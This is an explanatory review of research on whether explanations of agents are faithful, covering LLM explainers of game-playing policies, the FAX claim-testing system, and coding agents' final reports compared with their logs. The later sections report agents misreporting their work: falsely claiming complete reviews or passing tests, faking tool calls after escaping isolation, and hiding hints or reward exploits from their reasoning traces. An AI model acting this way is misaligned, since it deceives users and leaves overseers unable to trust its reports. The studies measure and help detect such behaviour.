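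The answer may also depend on more than the code. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household about to take a soap bottle from a bin. The language model had records of similar actions that had worked, and predicted that the agent would pick up the bottle, but the environment returned "Nothing happens." Nothing in the records showed that this command would fail. Better reasoning might have made the model less confident, but the model would still have needed to try the command or know the hidden condition to be sure of the result.

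### Knowing the environment and knowing the agent

Gross and Spieker call passing their test a necessary condition for faithful explanations because, they argue, any explanation of a policy makes claims about which actions are good or which states are dangerous. The test is necessary for explanations that rely on such claims, but some faithful explanations don't. If a robot avoids corridor A because its designers banned that corridor, an explainer can report the ban without knowing how it compares with other routes.

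Passing is certainly not sufficient. Suppose the robot on the wet floor has a learned policy that always drives directly. A language model that reasons perfectly would calculate that the detour has a better chance of success, 0.889 against 0.8. If asked why the robot drove directly, the model might answer that the robot made a mistake or was saving time. Both answers fit the description, but neither is based on information about the robot itself. The real reason might be that the robot's training never included a wet floor.

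The same is true of what-if questions. Asked what the robot would do if the direct route worked only 70% of the time, a perfect reasoner would say it would take the detour, because the detour would be even more clearly the better choice. But this robot would still drive directly. The answer describes what a sensible agent would do, and a user can't tell from the wording that it doesn't describe this robot.

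Language models also tend to assume that the agent had a good reason for its actions. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) found that three older models justified an electricity-grid agent's wrong actions in 80% to 95% of cases. However, they tested only 20 cases per model, and their prompt presumed the action was right.

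If an explainer always predicts what a sensible agent would do, better reasoning can raise its accuracy only to the rate at which the agent acts sensibly. Let r be the share of cases in which the explainer correctly works out the sensible action, and g the share in which the agent takes it. If the explainer's mistakes never happen to match the agent's, it is right in a share r × g of cases. With r = 0.85 and g = 0.8, that is 68%, and perfect reasoning would raise it to 80%. The limit is lower for the questions people are most likely to ask, because surprising behaviour prompts questions. If the agent did the sensible thing in only half of those cases, a perfect reasoner would be right in half of them.

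Having some of the agent's history raises the limit on how accurately a model can answer, but may not remove it. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) had language models infer an agent's preferences from its movements. The recorded movements fitted one to three of the possible preferences. Where they fitted three, the right response was to divide the probability among them, because confidently naming one would have been a guess.

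A wrong explanation can therefore come from faulty reasoning or from missing information, which need different fixes. If a model has the transition probabilities and still picks the wrong action as best, a stronger model or more reasoning time may correct the error. GPT-4.1 got the cause of a lane change in AXIS nearly backwards when it had no simulator. It may have misread the log, which a better model might not do. But even the best model couldn't tell apart two policies that fit everything in the prompt, like the two that always chose corridor B. A plain language model's low faithfulness in the Crafter test may reflect both problems, since the agents were trained to have different preferences and the model had to guess them.

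A tester can distinguish errors caused by missing information from errors in reasoning by adding the information and asking again. Gross and Spieker point out that their method also works for a particular policy. The model checker fixes the agent's choices and recalculates, which for the robot that always drives directly gives a success probability of 0.8 instead of 0.889. A tester could ask a language model about that robot twice, first with only the environment's description and then with the policy as well. Errors that disappeared the second time would be due to missing information, and the rest to reasoning. Gross and Spieker tested only questions about optimal behaviour, so they did not make this comparison.

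Even complete information about a learned policy is of little use to a language model unless the policy is run. A small neural network that controls a robot, with 10 inputs, two layers of 64 units and 4 possible actions, has about 5,000 weights. These weights determine every choice the robot would make, and someone could paste them into a prompt. But to work out what the robot would do in one new situation, the language model would have to carry out about 5,000 multiplications without a mistake that changed the result. It could write a short program to do the multiplications, but executing that program would be running the policy.

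## Whether testing each claim against the agent makes explanations reliable

Even if nobody can know what a learned policy would do without running it, a language model can still draft an explanation, as long as something checks the draft against the policy. Kim and colleagues built Faithful Agentic XAI (FAX) on this principle (XAI stands for explainable AI). AXIS runs simulations to find an explanation, while FAX also runs the policy after drafting one, to test particular claims in the draft before the user sees them.

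### The stone-pickaxe claim, step by step

In the game Crafter, an agent gathers materials, makes tools and deals with monsters. Suppose it has just chosen to make a stone pickaxe, and a user asks why. FAX works as follows:

1. The language model decides what it needs to know and calls some of its four tools. SHAP scores the inputs' contributions, and HIGHLIGHTS picks out important moments from the game. MACE searches for a small change to the situation that would make the agent choose differently. State Editing changes chosen features of the situation and runs the policy on the result.
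2. The model writes a draft, which includes the claim that the agent made the pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron.
3. It splits the draft into claims that it can test separately and notes the evidence for each. The iron claim may come from a SHAP score or only from general knowledge of the game, in which a player needs a stone pickaxe to mine iron. Neither is enough, so the model marks the claim for testing.
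4. It plans a test and writes down which result would support the claim and which would count against it. If iron matters, removing the iron from the agent's surroundings should change the action.
5. State Editing makes the change and runs the policy. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the model labels the claim refuted. If the agent does something else, the claim is corroborated. If the edit was invalid or the result is unclear, the claim is inconclusive.
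6. The model writes the final answer. It keeps corroborated claims, rewrites or drops refuted ones, and either omits inconclusive ones or says that they are uncertain.

FAX allows up to three tests per claim. Kim and colleagues use the pickaxe claim only as an illustration and don't report the result of testing it.

### Why a SHAP score cannot confirm a claim

During testing, FAX can use only State Editing and MACE, because their results come directly from running the policy on a particular state. SHAP also uses the model's outputs, but it averages them over many possible inputs, and the average can hide what matters in the case at hand. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, demonstrate this with a model that has two features:

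| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The first row is the case to explain. Changing feature 1 alone raises the output to 1.5, while changing feature 2 alone makes no difference.

SHAP looks at how the average output shifts as it fixes each feature at its actual value. The average is 0.75 with neither feature fixed, 1 with only feature 1 fixed, 1.25 with only feature 2 fixed, and 1 with both. A feature's score is its average effect over the two orders in which SHAP can fix them:

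Feature 1: ½ × (1 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1.25) = 0

Feature 2: ½ × (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

The feature that can change the output by itself scores 0, and the other feature scores 0.25. An explainer that put these scores into words would name the wrong feature, and two edits to the state would reveal the mistake.

How much this matters in practice varies. Létoffé and colleagues compared SHAP's rankings of the most important features with those of a logic-based method. The average overlap, where 1 means identical rankings, ranged from 0.84 on a small, simple dataset to zero on images of handwritten digits.

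Tools that read a network's internal activity have a similar weakness. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three such tools and asked it to predict whether editing a prompt would change another model's behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but rarely contained a claim that one caused the other. One tool's outputs included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

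### The Crafter benchmark

Kim and colleagues trained three policies with different rewards. Diamond Seeker gets extra reward for progress towards diamonds, Item Hoarder for a large inventory, and Pacifist loses reward for attacking monsters. Therefore, someone who knows the game but not the policy can easily give the wrong reason for an action.

The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with a policy, a moment in a game and a question. There are 10 why-questions, 11 what-ifs, 10 questions about plans and 10 "counterfactual" questions, which ask what conditions would lead to an action (for example, "When will the model sleep?").

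To score an explanation, a language model reads it and writes five predictions. Each prediction gives an edit to the agent's state and the action the agent should then take if the explanation is right. The policy is then run on the edited states, and the simulation accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct.

| Method | Why | What-if | Plan | Counterfactual | Average | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
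| FAX | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Same drafts, reflection only | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Same workflow, no testing stage | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Free use of tools | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| No tools | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Raw tool output | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 |

FAX did best on every kind of question. The fluency scores don't reflect this, since every system that used a language model to write its answers scored between 0.96 and 0.99. The strongest baseline overall, at 0.20, was a dashboard that showed the tools' output without a language model. On why-questions it scored 0.31, while no system that turned tool output into untested prose scored above 0.13. The language models may have lost or distorted some of the evidence when writing it up.

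In the reflection-only version, the model started from FAX's drafts and considered what to keep, revise or remove, but ran no tests. Reflecting on the drafts did not make them more faithful. Kim and colleagues scored this version in a separate evaluation, so its score of 0.18 is most fairly compared with the 0.40 that FAX got in that evaluation. FAX scored higher in 34 of the 41 scenarios.

FAX used about 39,000 tokens per question, compared with 15,000 for the same workflow without testing. Some of its advantage may come from having more observations of the policy's behaviour, rather than from testing particular claims. Kim and colleagues did not check this by comparing FAX with a system that ran the policy equally often without targeting particular claims.

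### What the 0.46 measures

A score of 0.46 does not mean that 46% of the statements in FAX's explanations are true. Suppose an explanation includes the true statement that Pacifist avoids monsters. The evaluator places a zombie to the agent's right and predicts the agent will step left. If the agent steps up instead, the prediction fails even though the statement is true. A false statement can also lead to a correct prediction by luck.

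The score also depends on how well the evaluator reasons about the game. With a smaller model as evaluator, FAX scored only 0.28, though it still came first.

The evaluator bases its predictions on the content of each explanation, so different explanations face different tests. An explanation that mentions one simple habit may get five easy tests, while one that describes a whole strategy gets harder ones. FAX's advantage does not seem to come from giving less information, since its answers scored 0.90 for informativeness, the same as the version without testing. But those ratings came from a language model told to judge how useful an explanation would seem for predicting the agent, whether or not it was correct. Kim and colleagues suggest also testing every explanation on the same fixed set of states.

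The benchmark may also favour FAX because it tests explanations with the same tool that FAX uses. For example, FAX might run a test in which the agent moves left when no iron is nearby, then include that result in its answer. If the evaluator turns that statement into a prediction, it repeats the experiment, and FAX is credited for a result it already had. The statement is faithful, but it doesn't show that the explanation helps with new situations. In separate tests on tabular data, Kim and colleagues gave less credit for edits copied from the explanation, but they don't describe doing this for Crafter.

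Mayne and colleagues compare predictions made with and without an explanation. The Crafter score has no such comparison, so some of the correct predictions may have been just as correct without the explanation. No one has tested whether people predict the agents better after reading FAX's answers.

### Knowing the task instead of the agent

Kim and colleagues also tried FAX on three tabular datasets that Slack and colleagues had used for TalkToModel. The programs being explained predicted diabetes, reoffending and credit risk. An evaluator was counted as correct if an edit moved the program's estimated probability in the direction the evaluator had predicted, so random explanations would score about 0.5.

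The language model without tools scored 0.74, ahead of FAX at 0.70 and TalkToModel at 0.65, although it could not query the programs it was explaining. It didn't need to, because anyone who knows that high blood glucose is a sign of diabetes can guess how a program trained on patient records will respond to it. Language models may even have seen the records during training. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised the opening rows of every dataset in its tests that was publicly available online before 2021.

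Kim and colleagues removed the most important feature from each dataset (glucose, number of prior crimes and loan amount) and retrained the programs to separate knowledge of the task from knowledge of the program. FAX scored 0.71 on the new versions. The score of the model without tools dropped to 0.60 in the paper's tables, or 0.68 in its text. That score fell most on reoffending and rose on diabetes, so this is weaker evidence than the averages suggest. Still, a model can score well on a familiar dataset without any information about the program.

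The same problem affects research on how neural networks work internally. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent that ran experiments to work out what parts of a language model do. Its explanations seemed competitive with those published by human researchers, but the model behind the agent had apparently memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues. The agent averaged 14 tool calls per part, yet did about as well as a model that interpreted a fixed set of results in one step.

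### Two causes and one edit

Suppose a Crafter agent goes to sleep when it is dark and its energy is low. The table shows what it would do under two possible rules.

| Light | Energy | Sleeps if either holds | Sleeps only if both hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | Low | Sleeps | Sleeps |
| Bright | Low | Sleeps | Stays awake |
| Dark | Full | Sleeps | Stays awake |
| Bright | Full | Stays awake | Stays awake |

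Under the first rule, the agent still sleeps when FAX makes the scene bright, so FAX rejects the claim that darkness mattered. The agent also still sleeps when FAX restores its energy, so FAX rejects the claim that low energy mattered. The final answer therefore omits both reasons, even though both were good.

Under the second rule, either edit keeps the agent awake. If the draft says only that the agent slept because it was dark, the test supports the claim, and the user may expect the agent to sleep every night, even when rested.

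Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates the first problem with a standard example from philosophy, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same time and either rock would have broken it. He recommends changing causes in combination and adding a cause where it was absent. For the sleeping agent, a tester could start with a bright scene and full energy, then add only darkness. If the agent falls asleep, darkness alone is enough to cause sleep.

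Mueller is writing about components inside neural networks, where he expects the effects of several causes usually to add up, so that removing one makes a visible difference. Effects may add up in some policies too. State Editing returns the agent's estimate of each action's value as well as its choice, so FAX could check whether the estimate for sleeping fell even though the agent still slept.

Testing every combination is impractical. A Crafter state has 104 editable features, which form 5,356 pairs. Testing only the pairs of causes named in the draft is much easier, since five causes form ten pairs.

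Even testing combinations may not identify the right cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit scores of men only. The bank rejects Alice, who has bad credit. If she were a man, the bank would check her credit and still reject her. If she had good credit, the bank would reject her without checking it. Changing both would presumably get her the loan, so the results follow the same pattern as those for the agent that sleeps if either condition holds. But the bank never checked Alice's credit, so only her gender explains the rejection.

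Urbaniak and colleagues address this by holding fixed the fact that Alice did not fail a credit check, and then changing her gender. She now gets the loan, which identifies gender as the cause. This method requires a model of the steps between input and decision. A programmer can read those steps in a hand-written policy, but they may be unknown in a learned one.

FAX also can't test a cause that the draft leaves out. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) call an explanation unsound if it cites factors that had no influence, and incomplete if it omits factors that did. Checking a draft's claims can reveal that it is unsound, but not that it is incomplete. In one of their examples, a language model choosing between two nurses preferred whichever candidate was the woman, but its explanations never gave gender as a reason.

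Luo and colleagues remove from the question everything the explanation doesn't mention, then have the model answer again. Because this method produces a new answer, which the unmentioned factors can't influence, it doesn't explain the original decision. But a similar removal could test explanations of an agent's behaviour. If the agent acts differently once every unmentioned feature is set to a neutral value, the explanation has probably left something out, unless the agent is reacting to how unusual the new state is.

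### Edited states that never occur in play

An edited state can look almost the same as the original and still be impossible to reach. *RACCER* (2023) notes that two game states can have similar features but be far apart in gameplay. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), similarity measures for agents should account for the fact that states follow one another in time, unlike the separate records in a dataset.

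In four of the 41 Crafter scenarios, the question is whether the agent would make another wood pickaxe if its pickaxe disappeared. Tools in Crafter don't wear out, so this never happens in normal play. FAX can correctly report what the policy does in that state. But the policy was never trained on such states, so its response may reveal little about why it acts as it does in ordinary ones. Kim and colleagues say that FAX should treat tests on impossible states as inconclusive, which works only if the language model identifies those states as impossible.

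An edit may also change several things at once. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such edits when they built their test set. In one of their clearest cases, the language model Gemma misdescribed what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed two of the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. Repeated runs like these are necessary when the planner is a language model. *From Plausible to Actionable* is more sceptical of testing language models this way, arguing that they may ignore the altered input and rely on what they learned in training, or behave oddly because of the alteration.

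One successful test is also weak evidence about other states. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) notes that the same change inside a network often has different effects on similar inputs. If edits to an agent's state have similarly inconsistent effects, a claim such as "the agent makes tools when iron is nearby" needs to be tested in several states, not just the one the user asked about.

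### Claims about purpose

The pickaxe claim is hard to test by removing the iron. An agent that wants iron might make the pickaxe before it has found any, to be ready when it does. It would then still make the pickaxe with the iron removed, and FAX would reject a true claim. If the agent did change its action, it might be because it treats iron as a sign that it is in a cave, and FAX would support a false claim.

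A better test would let the game continue after the edit and check whether the agent goes to collect iron once some becomes available. State Editing returns only the next action, so FAX would need a simulator for this. The benchmark also tests only predictions of single actions in edited states, so FAX's 0.48 on plan questions doesn't show that it can forecast a sequence of actions.

Some claims about purpose are too vague to predict any specific action. For example, "The agent is preparing for later" fits gathering wood, making tools and going to sleep. FAX should label such a claim inconclusive, but the user still won't know what the agent was trying to do.

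### Misreading good evidence

Language models may also fail to draw the right conclusion from a well-designed test. Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, gave seven models simulated organisms, each with 20 genes and a hidden fault. The models could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects, and then had to name the fault and propose a treatment. On the medium-difficulty organisms, Claude Opus 4.6 always found a working treatment but identified the fault in only 55% of cases.

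The models usually had relevant evidence when they failed to find the right fault. When several faults fitted the initial symptoms and experiments could tell them apart, the models ran at least one experiment that did so in 91% of sessions. They named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions.

To find out why, Gogleva and colleagues showed the models complete records of experiments and two possible faults. When the record also stated the result each fault would produce in each experiment, the models chose the correct fault in 88% to 100% of cases. When they had to work out those results themselves, this fell to between 51% and 74%. FAX depends on the same skill, because its language model has to work out what the agent would do if a claim were true.

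The models were also poor at recognising uninformative results. When two faults predicted nearly the same measurement, the models tended to choose the one with the slightly closer prediction instead of calling the result inconclusive. FAX could similarly label a claim corroborated when it should label it inconclusive.

Models identified the fault in 71% of sessions when they tested the true cause in both directions, for example by raising and lowering the same gene, and in 4% when they tested it in only one direction. This fits Mueller's advice, but the models may have tested the right gene more thoroughly because they already suspected it.

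A stronger language model would probably help. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) evaluated a similar cycle of proposing, testing and revising explanations for components inside neural networks. With the weakest of the four language models it used, only 41.2% of the hypotheses were fully grounded in the model's own observations. Kim and colleagues used only Qwen3-32B to write explanations for the Crafter benchmark, so FAX might do better with one of the leading models of late 2026.

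Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the explanations from their own experiments to be partly wrong or incomplete, so they use only the measured results as correct answers. An explainer could similarly show users each test result next to the claim based on it. A result such as "With the iron removed, the agent still made the pickaxe" would be true even if the language model drew the wrong conclusion from it.

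## Whether a language-model agent's account matches what it did and why

FAX has to run a policy to test a claim, but checking some claims requires only a complete log. For example, if a language-model agent reports that it read every file in a folder, the log shows whether it did. The agent's account of why it did something is harder to check, because the log may contain its reasoning trace but not the computation behind its actions.

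Most of the evidence about what agents did comes from coding agents, which are language models that read and edit files and run commands for a programmer. At the end of a task, the agent writes a message describing its work, and many programmers read little besides this message.

### Reviews with unread files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test of how often such messages are wrong. In each of its five tasks, the prompt asks an agent to review between 100 and 519 files, write a short report and describe what its review covered. In one task the agent audits the security of a billing service, and in another it checks 240 mathematical proofs. The researchers tested twelve models and ran nearly all of them 20 times on each task.

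A program then checked the record of each run. It counted a file as covered if the agent had received at least one line that appears in no other file, so a single search result was enough. If the agent had missed any files, another language model compared the list of missed files with the agent's report and judged whether the report disclosed the gap, failed to mention it or falsely claimed a complete review. When this model judged each case eight times, it reached the same decision every time in 91% of cases.

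In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of the reports on these incomplete reviews, 80.4% were misleading, meaning they either did not mention the gap or claimed there was none. This rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Smyth and colleagues also planted one to four defects in each task, such as a fraud alarm that could no longer trigger a response. The table shows how many the agents missed.

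| Review and report | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent covered every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Incomplete, and the report admits it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Incomplete, and the report doesn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Incomplete, but the report claims a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that covered every file. The main cause was unread material. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, but their users knew that someone still had to look at the remaining files.

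Some reports were very inaccurate. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full.

An agent can cover more files by delegating parts of the work to subagents, which are other language-model agents that report back to it. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to delegate raised the average share of files covered from 87% to 97%. Misleading reports fell from about 46% of all runs to about 30%, because far fewer reviews had gaps. Among the reviews that still had gaps, however, the share of misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%.

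An agent may describe a file wrongly even after reading it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model one proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form and approved the proof. It also reported in those runs that every step had a justification, although the faulty step was the only one that had none. The researchers suggest that the model may have recognised a familiar argument and reproduced it instead of checking the one in the file.

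These rates don't apply to coding agents in general. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce false reports, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in only about 2%. The results are compatible because Transluce counted severe cases among all sessions, while the 80.4% includes every misleading report on an incomplete review.

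### What summaries leave out

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their logs, using a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a message mentioned 9.4% of the agent's actions. They also asked a language model to list the types of action the agent had taken, from the message alone. Its lists scored 0.20 on average, where 1 would be a perfect match with the log.

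The 9.4% figure is low largely because each claim could match at most one action. "I updated all twelve test files" would count as mentioning one edit. The median session had 59 actions, and the median message made four claims. At those medians, a message could mention at most 4 of 59 actions, or 7%. The figure confirms that messages are much shorter than logs, but it doesn't show that the messages leave out anything important. In sessions where the programmer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions left out was only about 1.6 percentage points higher.

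Whether the claims are true matters more, but the study's measure of this failed its own validation check. A program matched claims to the log when they named a file or a command, and a language model judged most of the others. Together they found no support for 35.3% of the claims. To check the language model, a human coder judged 99 of the same claims without seeing its verdicts. The model had found support for 67% of them, but the coder found support for only 36%. The two agreed on 56%, which is not much better than chance.

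Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore report the 35.3% but conclude from it only that the true figure is probably higher. The hand check can't replace the 35.3%, because it sampled only claims that the program couldn't match. Some of the unsupported claims were plainly wrong, though. One agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests.

The study also examined whether messages describe the agent's plan instead of its work. The researchers reduced the plan P, the log L and the message R to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

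repair = LCS(R, P) ÷ |R| − LCS(R, L) ÷ |R|.

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the message. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, edits one and stops, then reports that it made the edit and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan, but only the edit is in the log, so the score is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive score means the message fits the plan better than it fits the log.

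The median score across 2,327 sessions was zero, but scores tended to be higher when the agent had departed further from its plan (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation may come from the measures themselves, because a skipped step, such as never running the tests, counts as a departure from the plan and can also lower the message's match with the log. Still, a programmer has good reason to check the log when an agent has departed from its plan.

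Leaving something out of these summaries is different from stating something false, and a programmer who asked for a bug fix doesn't want a list of 59 commands. But an omission misleads when readers will assume there was nothing else to report, as they would with a description of what a review covered. In OverclaimBench, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" but didn't mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

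### Answering from the log

The user could ask that agent, "Which files did you not open?" A program can answer exactly by removing from the list of files every file whose contents reached the agent. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage this way, without relying on a language model's judgement. A language model could still turn the user's question into a search of the log and put the result into words, as in the translator design.

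The log is a better source than the agent for what the agent did, because the software that runs the agent records each action as it happens. The agent writes its message afterwards and can describe an action that never took place. A reader can also use a complete log to check the order of actions, such as whether the agent ran the tests after its last edit, and to confirm that an action did not happen.

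Some logs contain enough detail to compare an agent's account with what it did. *AgentLogs* (2026) describes a collection of 635,886 coding sessions from GitHub, a website for sharing and developing software. Each log contains the prompt, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call (a command the agent issued) with its result. According to the paper, finding out why a project closed an agent's proposed change requires the log, because the proposal doesn't record how the session went.

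However, a log records events, and the user may be asking about an outcome, a distinction made in *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which sets out a format for such logs. If an agent ran the tests, the log should include the results, but finding out whether the bug is gone may require a new test. Subagents also often have separate logs, which Smyth and colleagues had to collect before they could tell which files a review had covered.

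An agent's log is reliable only if the agent can't edit it, because an agent that can may falsify it. In 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to run in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues report that METR investigated and found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

### Planting a hint

The reasoning text in a log may include a reason for an action, but it doesn't show whether that reason had any effect. One way to check is to add a known influence to the prompt and see whether the model's explanation mentions it. Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features influenced the models' answers, but their explanations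 did not mention them.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used a version with four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It answers the question again with a hint added, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. The hinted answer is always wrong.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. A judge, usually another language model, reads the reasoning trace and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

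The result is the share of influenced answers whose traces acknowledge the hint. If the hint changes 30 of 100 answers, and the traces for 12 of those 30 acknowledge it, the result is 40%.

In a 2025 study, Anthropic gave reasoning models hints to the answers of test questions. When a model used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

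Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 questions. The average acknowledgement rate was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models did not consistently score higher. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. This doesn't show that models have improved, because Young's study used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the company serving the model may have updated it.

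The choice of judge makes a large difference. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched each trace for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent only the traces that contained none of them to a panel of three other language models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
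| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the highest rate in the right-hand column and the second lowest in the other. A word search counts any mention of the professor as acknowledgement, even though a trace can mention the professor and then justify the answer on other grounds. A mention is useful for identifying possible influences, but it is not enough to show what decided the answer.

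Users who see only the final answer learn much less. In another keyword search, about 87.5% of reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, 93% of traces mentioned it and no final answers did. Young suggests that models suppress mention of the hint, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them only to select an answer.

Hint tests have two other weaknesses. Young ran each question once without the hint and once with it, so some models may have switched to the hinted answer by chance, and a trace that didn't mention the hint would then have been accurate. The tests also cover only the influences a researcher thinks to plant. A tester could give the delivery planner a note that the last driver took corridor B, then check whether the note changes the route and whether the trace mentions it. Even if the trace always mentioned such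 notes when they changed the route, the tester would not know whether a possible blockage was the planner's real reason for choosing corridor B last Tuesday.

### Why a partial trace can still be useful

Traces that sometimes leave out an influence can still reveal it to someone who reads enough of them. Suppose the note about the last driver changes the planner's route on many trips, and this influence appears in the trace for 70% of those trips. If the omissions are independent, an engineer who reads five of these traces has only about a 0.2% chance (0.3⁵) of finding no sign of the influence. But a passenger who asks about one of these trips has a 30% chance of reading a trace that omits it. Reading more traces doesn't help if the planner always leaves out a certain kind of influence.

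A trace may also help people check the agent's answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring whether a person can follow a trace and whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer, and treats both as separate from faithfulness. If a trace gives a complete calculation showing that corridor B is the safer route, an engineer can verify that calculation whether or not it determined the planner's choice.

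METR found that traces almost always show the main steps, but this finding applied only to tasks the models could not do without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning.

Developers may be able to improve the traces. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that runs a model on pairs of original and altered inputs, then trains it to write traces that let a reader predict its answer to the altered input.

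### Asking a model what would change its mind

A user can also ask the model what would have changed its decision. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. His doctor asks what would have to change for it to predict a low risk, and the model replies that a blood pressure of 110 would be enough. The doctor can check this by starting a new conversation and giving the model the same description with a blood pressure of 110.

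Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this test on seven models. They used small artificial datasets about incomes, house prices and heart disease, with between 1,600 and 1,936 cases each. Because each dataset contained every combination of a few features, they could run the model on all of them and find the smallest change that would alter its prediction. They then measured how far each suggested change overshot:

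excess distance = size of the model's change − size of the smallest change that works

The size of a change is a fraction of the largest possible difference between two cases. If a change of 0.1 would have been enough and the model suggested 0.6, the excess is 0.5.

Without further instructions, OpenAI's o3 always suggested a change that worked, but its average excess was 0.16 for incomes, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. When asked to describe a house it would value at over $1.5 million, it often picked the largest in the dataset, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This answer is correct, but the user learns almost nothing from it about where the model's valuation crosses $1.5 million.

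When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small. On the income data, the share of changes that worked fell from an average of 97% to 36%. Across all the datasets, the models found the exact smallest change in only 15% of cases.

Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of these failures. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never explicitly tried to predict its own response, and it often reasoned as if some other model would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own behaviour step by step raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%. Unstable predictions did not explain the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for one model, 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording. Poor arithmetic did not explain the failures for the stronger models either, since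 o3 could compare the sizes of changes perfectly.

Some models also fail at open-ended tasks. In an example from *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025), a model had to rewrite an arithmetic problem so that the answer would be 25, but the correct answer to the new problem was 22.

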